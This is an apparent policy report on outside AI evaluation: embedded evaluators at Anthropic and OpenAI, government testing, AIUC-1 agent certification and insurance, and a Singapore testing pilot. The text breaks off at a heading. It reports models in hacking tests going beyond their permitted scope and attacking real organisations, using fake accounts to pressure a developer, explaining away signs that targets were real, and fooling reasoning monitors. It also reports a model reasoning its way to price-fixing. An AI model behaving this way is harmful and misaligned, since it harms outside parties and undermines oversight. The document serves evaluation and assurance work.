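Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Among other conditions, evaluators must hold no shares in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially.

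According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require redactions. One of two METR reports of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

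METR was free to publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

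The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly disagrees with Anthropic. METR accepted that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing its research, though it used free tokens, the units in which developers bill for the use of a model. Donors fund METR's work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also test Anthropic's models, under a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture earns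 money by helping companies use AI, so it may have a commercial interest in the models doing well. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information embedded evaluators should see.

METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit, and adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote in September. METR has since published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that social ties have not silenced it. The point about authority still holds, because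 Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its government supervisors away.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good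 Evaluators*, 2026).

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and selected records of training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also had to approve the people Transluce sent. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

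It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released, even though a model in internal use may most need outside scrutiny. But the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

Apollo's terms allow it to publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

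| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models and records; for Transluce, OpenAI decides on anything further |
| Payment | None for METR's assessment; free tokens | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but under Apollo's terms not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
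| Timing of reports | METR publishes without a veto | Transluce and Apollo publish their own reports; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What evaluators may disclose about limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot and thinks well of the assessors, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce also calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

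The assessors at OpenAI have one indirect way to stop a release. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch over safety concerns, so an alarming report from Transluce would reach people with the power to act. Anthropic itself decides whether to release a model, and it has written that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

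### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model without money from donors or the developer, but it needs the developer's cooperation. For its hacking tests in July 2026, it used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that lacked the usual safeguards against cyberattacks and were unavailable to ordinary customers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had an earlier name when it signed voluntary agreements with both companies in 2024 to examine new models before and after release. A government body that depends on voluntary access can warn a developer, but the agreement gives it no power to hold back a model.

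The newsletter Transformer criticized government testing in the headline of an April 2026 article, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The private and public testers also overlap. METR works with the UK institute, belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods miss a problem, several governments and companies could miss it too.

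### What a deployer can learn from a system card

The retailer is more likely to see a model's system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and their results, than a report on a training run. Outside evaluators contribute to these cards. For the GPT-5.6 Sol card of July 2026, Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*.

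After publishing Claude Mythos 5's card, Anthropic described a gap in the tests behind it. The card included two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, that measure whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. It also included evidence that the model does not always write down everything it is thinking, so people who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning could miss something.

Anthropic had also described reckless behaviour and self-serving reasoning in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, reasoned its way to fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When a faulty test created these conditions, Mythos 5 attacked real companies. Anthropic's pre-release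 checks had given no warning of misbehaviour that serious.

A retailer can learn from such a card which problems to look for. If a model has broken a rule to increase profits after producing reasoning that justified it, the tester of the refund agent should include cases where wrongly refusing a refund would save the retailer money. The card can also help the builder choose between models.

Results for the model alone, including those in the card, don't show whether the refund agent will respect the $100 limit. Even the hacking results need careful interpretation, because developers often test hacking with safeguards off. The retailer will usually get the model with those safeguards on, and in a harness that the developer has never examined.

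### Tests that reached real companies

In the faulty tests of 2026, models trying to break into simulated networks broke into real ones. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Other disclosures followed.

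| Who ran the test | Whose models | Why they could reach the internet | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in an environment built by the testing firm Irregular | Anthropic's | A misconfiguration | Anthropic, in some cases months afterwards | 30 July and 9 September |
| Irregular | OpenAI's | A misconfiguration | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
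| The UK's AI Security Institute | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | The institute allowed it, so that models could fetch tools | The institute's security monitoring, three days into the test | 4 August |

Meta and Google later confirmed that models of theirs had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic judged that the most serious impact was on a real company with the same name as the invented target of an exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it, including one at a security company whose systems the model then entered. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real. OpenAI (2026)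 describes how its model also attacked a real website because an invented target had the same name.

The UK institute's tests also affected individuals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had told the models which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Newer models behaved better in a later test, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they were better trained or better at recognising tests.

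When Anthropic contacted the three attacked organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search and found it in August while collecting records for METR to examine. Preparing for outside review thus helped uncover an incident before METR had investigated anything. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

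Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task regardless of harm. It conceded that it had relied too much on the models' statements about what they believed. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

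### What a tester owes to people outside the test

Anthropic traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it, and neither company checked before the runs began. A retailer and its hired tester could make the same mistake, each assuming the other had disconnected the real payment system, so their contract should name the person who checks.

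Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

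Anthropic also wants testers to state limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the model discovers a connection, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may lead the model to conclude that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way. They should give the agent a way to stop as well, because in the January incident the model broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

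Monitoring has to cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A live monitor that could block actions reliably caught such behaviour.

Most of this applies to the refund agent, although it cannot hack anybody. If a tester invents a customer email address that belongs to a real person, the agent may email that person about a purchase they never made. Testers can avoid this by using the domain names that internet standards reserve for examples. They should also block outgoing mail.

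Evaluators also have to protect their own systems, because they hold secrets that attackers want. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key that gave access to publicly available models. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

When a test causes harm, whoever discovers it should quickly tell the victims and make the facts public. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, but didn't tell OpenAI until six days later. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the first incidents, and has written that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That commits it to repairing its procedures, but neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's August account mentions compensation for the companies their models attacked.

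### How much assurance belongs at the top of the chain

There is a good case for putting most of the effort into testing models. Many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect thousands of deployers, and fixing it can help them all. Only the developer can make that fix. For instance, Anthropic found that adding certain exercises to training reduced a model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. A retailer can add rules around its agent but cannot change that tendency.

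Some faults are also visible only from inside the company. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding cheating. It suspects that remaining flaws of this kind contributed to the summer's incidents. A tester with only the finished refund agent could not discover these flaws.

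The embedded evaluators, however, are not examining agents like the retailer's. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's November reports concerned Anthropic's research. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that performance depends partly on the set-up around the model.

The incidents support that view. Anthropic calculated that the safeguards it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks, so the same behavior was far more dangerous without those safeguards than it would have been with them. The safeguards are designed to detect hacking, though, and an agent that sends $90 to the wrong customer is using its payment tool as intended. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI are unlikely to notice that mistake.

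The evaluators could not take on this work either. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. It makes sense for evaluators to examine what only a developer can show them or fix, while someone closer to the shop tests the assembled agent. Deployers would benefit more from the evaluators' work if evaluators published the conditions under which a model tends to misbehave, even where they have to withhold the evidence. One such condition is a task with no permitted solution. The refund agent's tester can reproduce it in an afternoon by switching off the payment tool and having a customer demand the money at once, then watching whether the agent waits for an employee or finds another way to pay.

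## AIUC-1: a private certificate for agents, tied to insurance

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI will not examine the refund agent, so its builder needs other outside evidence to show a retailer. One option is to buy AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard behind the certificate, tests each agent against it, and sells insurance for agents.

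AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* gives the company's legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC (a public benefit corporation, or for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and reports that it raised $15 million that month at a valuation of about $57 million. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani led insurance work as a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and has been chief operating officer of METR, the nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic.

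The founders explained their reasoning in a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, whose host had invested in AIUC. They argued that an insurer needs a list of good practices to tell careful agent builders from careless ones, and that the list is of little use unless somebody checks that builders follow it. Builders will accept the checks because they want insurance, and want it cheaper. The oldest precedent Kvist gave is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752, which wrote rules on how far apart houses should stand and sent people to inspect them. A later one is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products. In these examples the insurers ran or funded the inspections and lost money when a building burned, so they had good reason to want strict inspectors. AIUC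 divides these roles differently.

### From the gap review to the certificate

The builder first decides which of its agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for computer security, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions on their own or handle the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then compare the builder's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard. They help the builder write or build whatever is missing. Once that is done, AIUC tests the agent by attacking it.

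An outside auditor checks the builder's controls. BSI, the British standards body, calls this part the operational controls audit. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the audit as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and controls. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that also does these audits, adds that the auditor must examine the code, configuration and logs of the product in use. AIUC decides which firms may act as auditors. The first was Schellman, and Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November 2026.

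AIUC then reviews the audit and its own test results and decides whether to issue the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance and Schellman estimate that the whole process takes about four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, on the website of the customer-service agent Fin, gives an estimate of up to ten weeks. The certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months, and the auditor returns for the annual renewal.

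The auditor examines evidence about the agent, but AIUC is the only outsider in the process that tries to make the agent misbehave. The standard calls for the builder to appoint "qualified third-party assessors" for the recurring tests and to keep records of their independence. AIUC currently fills this role. It is independent of the builder, but it also wrote the requirements and issues the certificate.

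### What the builder has to show

AIUC published a version of the standard on 15 July 2026. It contains 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, from a firm that sells security testing for AI, notes that AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, so a builder applying in December should check for a newer release. These are the requirements that matter most for an agent that can act:

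| Requirement | What the builder needs | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Outside attacks at least quarterly, including prompt injection | Testers hide instructions in emails and order notes |
| C002 | The builder's own tests before release, and a responsible person's approval | The builder runs its refund scenarios and a manager signs off the results |
| C010, C011 | Outside tests at least every three months for harmful or off-topic replies | Testers try to get insults, false promises or medical advice |
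| C012 | The same for other serious risks on the builder's own list | Testers check for wrongly refused refunds, if the builder listed them |
| D003 | Technical limits on which tools the agent can use and how | The payment tool rejects anything above $100 |
| D004 | Outside tests of those limits at least every three months | Testers try to get $140 paid |
| E004 | A list of changes that need approval, and a person accountable for each | A named manager approves a switch to a newer model |
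| E006 | Documented checks on the supplier of the model | The builder reviews how the model developer handles customer data |
| E017 (optional) | Documents describing the system | The builder explains how the agent works and where its data comes from |

AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". The "mays" are supplemental, so a builder can leave them out. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing for an earlier version, counted 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. The applicable requirements also depend on what an agent can do, so an agent that writes code faces some that the refund agent does not.

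In its July filing with the Financial Stability Board, AIUC identifies five whole requirements as optional. They are E017 and the requirements to flag risky outputs for a person to review (C007), keep monitoring the agent for the risks on the builder's list (C008), let users pause or stop the agent (C009), and run a quality management system (E013). The certificate alone therefore does not show that an agent has a stop button, and a retailer that wants one has to ask for it.

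E017 is optional, and one of its supplemental controls is a document that divides security duties between the platform and the company deploying the agent. Without that document, the builder could assume that the retailer has set a refund limit while the retailer assumes that the limit came with the product, even if both have complete records of their own work.

Documents are also the main evidence for several other requirements. A builder meets E006 with records of its supplier checks, and E004 with a policy and signed approvals. For C002, it can show records of tests it ran itself. The two requirements in the society group concern misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The main control for these is to hold the model developer's own test results, so the certificate may add little to the model's system card on those risks.

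In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind the safety and society groups, because documentation alone can satisfy requirements there. He is right about the society group. The safety group is more mixed. It includes the builder's list of risks, which is a document, but C010 to C012 require someone outside the company to test the agent every quarter.

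E004 requires the builder to approve and test certain changes to the agent internally before releasing them. AIUC's examples include a different model, important edits to the agent's standing instructions, new or removed guardrails, and anything that raises or lowers test performance by 10%. These changes don't trigger an earlier outside test. If the builder replaced the model the day after a quarterly test, retailers could use the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested it. The builder's list also cannot cover changes that the retailer makes, such as raising the refund limit to $500.

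### The refund agent under D003 and D004

Suppose the builder submits the refund agent for certification. For D003, the auditor checks the configuration to see which tools the agent may call and whether the payment tool checks each request before acting on it. The auditor also looks for a limit on transactions and a record of every tool call. Under D004, the tester tries to get past these controls by persuading the agent to carry out unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its purpose. The tester might ask for $140 in two payments of $70, request another customer's delivery address, or get the agent to grant a discount it isn't authorised to grant.

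Together, these two requirements are a sensible check on the failure that would worry the retailer most. An auditor who saw only the configuration could miss a second payment route. If a tester had only the agent's behaviour to go on, they would not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a firm limit in the software. AIUC has both kinds of evidence when it decides on the certificate.

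The retailer's rule limits the agent to refunds of $100 and requires an employee to approve anything larger, but the audit may not cover the approval step. Human approval for sensitive actions is control D003.4, which is supplemental. An agent can meet the mandatory part of D003 whether it refuses every refund above $100 or sends larger ones to an employee through an approval screen that nobody has tested. If the builder has not selected D003.4, the retailer should itself test whether the agent waits for the employee's answer before it pays.

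The builder also sells the same agent to many shops, each with its own limit, database and refund policy, and AIUC cannot attack them all every quarter. A test in the builder's demonstration shop can show that the payment tool enforces a limit when somebody has set one, but not whether this retailer has set one or what the tool does when an employee leaves the field blank. AIUC itself tells financial regulators that a supplier's certificate does not establish that a particular deployment is properly configured.

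The July text also sets no pass mark. It requires outside testers to try unauthorised tool calls, but gives no number of successful calls at which AIUC must refuse or withdraw the certificate. In AIUC's refund example, the assessment report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk. Two agents with the same certificate may have very different reports, so a retailer should ask the builder for the report.

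### What certificate holders have disclosed

Certified companies have announced that they passed, and some have said how many tests they faced. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, reported "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" in an announcement quoted by ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*. According to AgentCertified, a website about certifying agents, AIUC requires over 5,000 simulated attacks before it provides insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, got this insurance in February 2026. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting-software company BlackLine obtained its certificate in November and calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so.

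The numbers show how many attacks were attempted, but not how many succeeded. The same count of 5,000 simulations could describe an agent that resisted every attack or one that failed against 200 of them. Even with no failures, an agent's true failure rate could be about 0.06%, or higher if the attacks were similar to each other or different from those the agent will face in use.

UiPath, ElevenLabs and BlackLine do not appear to have published failure rates from the first round of tests or after repairs. One reason may be the standard's requirement B003, under which companies should limit what they reveal about their AI systems in case it helps attackers. AIUC's examples of what to hold back include performance metrics. It is reasonable to keep a successful attack secret on these grounds, but the case for withholding the share of attacks that worked in each category is weaker, because buyers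 would learn much more from that figure than attackers would. A builder could also show such figures to a retailer in confidence.

Insurers may learn more than buyers do. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that they can feed the results of simulated attacks into their pricing models, because they have so few past claims to work from. The results supply only part of what a price needs. For one kind of attack, roughly,

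expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × average loss per success.

A test can estimate the share of attacks that succeed, but not how many people will attack a given shop or how much they will take before somebody stops them. If 10,000 fraudulent requests a year reach the refund agent, 1% succeed and each success costs $100, the retailer loses $10,000. With ten times as many requests, it loses $100,000, even though the agent and its test results are the same.

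Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently, and agents built on the same model may fail together. In the 2025 public competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A new attack could therefore lead many certified builders to file claims in the same week.

### How it differs from SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A retailer that buys software has probably come across SOC 2, a report on a company's controls over its information systems, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for risks and how managers review them. AIUC-1 is narrower than either because it covers one agent, though it looks similar on a sales page.

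| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent and the controls on it | A company's information systems | A company's management of AI |
| Who sets the criteria | AIUC | AICPA | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Who checks | Auditors whom AIUC accredits, and AIUC itself | Licensed independent accountants | Accredited certification bodies |
| Attacks on the agent | At least every three months | Outside its scope | Not its purpose |

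A builder could hold a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its agent pays anyone who claims to be a manager. An agent may also resist every attack while its builder stores customers' addresses carelessly. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around the agent and AIUC-1 covers the agent itself.

Unlike AIUC-1 at its launch, the two older schemes also have the backing of an established body that does not depend on one start-up. Sensiba lists the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory among those that helped develop AIUC-1. But AIUC itself accredits the auditors, and Zeltser concludes that AIUC calls AIUC-1 a "standard" on its own authority.

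That may be changing. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines the two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Ten days after the announcement, the AICPA was consulting the public on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

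The partnership gives AIUC-1 the credibility of a profession with long experience checking other companies' claims, and buyers will get evidence about the company and the agent together. It does less for AIUC's independence, because AIUC still wrote the part about agents. The AICPA, which might have judged AIUC-1 impartially, also now has an interest in its success.

### The certifier's own interests

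Zeltser first criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which lets the builder decide what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to certify. A builder could certify a version of the refund agent that only answers questions, then advertise the certificate to shops that buy the version with a payment tool. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July, but the requirements it published that month do not include it. Buyers can protect themselves by comparing the tools, model version and data in the report with those of the agent they are about to install. Zeltser considers a vague description such as "the agent" a warning sign.

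The builder also chooses its auditor, and audit firms want to be hired again. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. An auditor who examined the refund agent's payment logs closely might lose the client to one who accepted a screenshot. AIUC could presumably exert some control over quality by withdrawing accreditation from lax firms, but it also needs enough auditors to serve its customers.

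Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's staff also help the builder fix the agent's weaknesses before AIUC tests it, which creates a conflict that Zeltser doesn't mention, because a failed test could reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. The help probably makes agents safer, particularly when a small builder has no security team, but a separate tester would be freer to report that it hadn't worked.

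Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and an agency that gives a low rating risks losing the business. He writes that this contributed to inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. AIUC itself modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

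The founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict that rating agencies never had. If AIUC certifies and insures a bad agent, they argue, the losses will hurt AIUC.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

The reply is persuasive only if AIUC bears a substantial share of those losses. A firm that sells insurance can carry the risk itself, or arrange policies for other insurers and earn a commission. A firm on commission earns more when it sells more policies, while the other insurers pay the claims.

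A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let F be what AIUC earns from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, p the chance of an insured loss, L the size of that loss, and s the share of it that AIUC bears. Certifying the agent then pays, on average, whenever

F > s × p × L.

In an invented example, F is $50,000, p is 10% and L is $2 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. If AIUC bore all of that loss, it would lose $150,000 on average by certifying the agent, and it should refuse. If it bore a tenth, it would gain $30,000 on average, and if it bore none, it would keep the full $50,000. In this example, AIUC has a financial reason to turn the builder away only if it bears more than a quarter of the loss.

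The founders' statements suggest that other companies carry much of the risk. In the November 2025 interview, Dattani said insurers do not want a lax standard "because they're the ones paying". TBPN Digest reports that the ElevenLabs policy has "backing from traditional insurers" and that AIUC works with existing insurers instead of building its own distribution. Mindgard treats the standard and the insurance as two separate AIUC businesses. In its July 2026 declaration of interests to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance but mentioned neither premiums nor losses.

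Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million on the premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. One such loss would be five times what AIUC raised, so the company could not sensibly insure that risk without larger companies behind it.

AIUC may still have money at stake. It might bear a share of each loss or receive a commission that shrinks when claims are high, and either would lend some support to the founders' reply. AIUC does not appear to have published the terms, but disclosing its share of insured losses would largely answer Korman and Zeltser. Until it does, buyers should not rely on AIUC's own exposure to keep the tests strict.

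A better argument for AIUC does not require it to pay any claims. The insurers behind its policies lose money if the certificate is worthless, and they will see the claims. They could demand harder tests, raise prices or leave, and AIUC would lose an important part of its business. Rating agencies also depended on their reputation and still issued inflated ratings. But the bonds they rated had many buyers, few of whom could check a rating, whereas a handful of insurers with claims data can put pressure on one small company. The weakness of this argument is that the pressure may come too late. Serious failures may be rare for years while AIUC earns fees on every certificate, and by the time claims arrive the builder may have replaced the agent several times.

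Any such pressure is also absent when an agent's builder buys the certificate without a policy, or when the policy excludes the harm. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and data leaks. The same policy would probably cover the refund agent inventing a promise of a refund. It is less clear whether the insurer would pay if a prompt injection got the agent to send $90 to a thief, because the agent would have followed an instruction rather than made something up. ElevenLabs and AIUC do not appear to have published the policy's exclusions, price or upper limit. Neely advises company directors to ask their AI suppliers who insures them and what the insurer has excluded.

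The retailer may already have some cover without knowing it. An AIUC study with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI found that many ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude harm done by AI. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, this "silent" cover is concentrated in policies for cyberattacks, directors' liability, general liability and mistakes by technology firms. Some insurers, including CFC, have begun to write AI into their policies explicitly. Kvist expects disputes like those of the 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether old policies covered computer risks, before cyber insurance became a separate product. AIUC sells separate insurance for AI, so it gains if companies doubt their old policies, but a retailer can find out whether it is covered by asking its insurer in writing.

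Even good insurance would not cover the refund agent's most common mistakes. In the ElevenLabs case, the company that builds the agents holds the policy, and a retailer using an insured builder's agent might have to claim against the builder before any insurer paid. Business policies also usually make the policyholder pay the first part of each loss. A thief who extracted 5,000 refunds of $100 in one night would cause a $500,000 loss, which might be large enough to claim, but a single refund to the wrong customer would not be. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss and the retailer may never hear of it, so no one files a claim and no premium rises. The retailer can find those refusals only by testing for them or by having an employee read a sample of the complaints the agent turned down.

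## Singapore: independent testers matched with companies that deploy AI

The retailer could also hire a testing firm itself, but it would have to find one and judge whether it was any good. Since 2025, Singapore's government has tried to make this easier through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the digital economy, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They introduce companies to outside testers and write testing guides. Since October 2026 they have also accredited testing firms, but they do not certify agents.

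### The pilot of 2025

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the foundation focused on applications because most testing work concerned the safety of models, whereas a hospital or bank depends on the whole application built around a model. A mistake that is tolerable at a staff help desk may be dangerous in a hospital.

The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how people tested such applications and to help a market for outside testing develop. Each application had to use at least one large language model (or a similar model that handles images or sound) and be live or intended to go live. The testers had to examine the application's behaviour, not just the model or the company's procedures, and come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application.

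By May 2025 the organisers had matched 17 companies that deploy AI with 16 testing firms, across ten industries including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users, and most had a human in the loop. Few therefore resembled an agent that pays customers on its own.

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. AI Verify Foundation quotes Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, who called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" compared with choosing the tests and interpreting the results. Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with their industry's rules, and avoiding offensive or harmful content. They seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check the content of applications that outsiders would use.

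No participant already had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic cases, unusual ones and attacks, often with help from AI. The refund agent's tester would have the same problem, because no public collection of customer complaints includes this retailer's return window or its two customers with nearly the same name.

Testers most often used human reviewers and AI judges to grade the answers. AI Verify Foundation concluded that people alone could not keep up with the volume, but that AI judges needed careful design and regular comparison with human verdicts. The later joint exercise supports that caution, since AI judges disagreed with people about a quarter of the time. The foundation also advised testers to look at the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and considered this necessary for agents.

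### How the sandbox works

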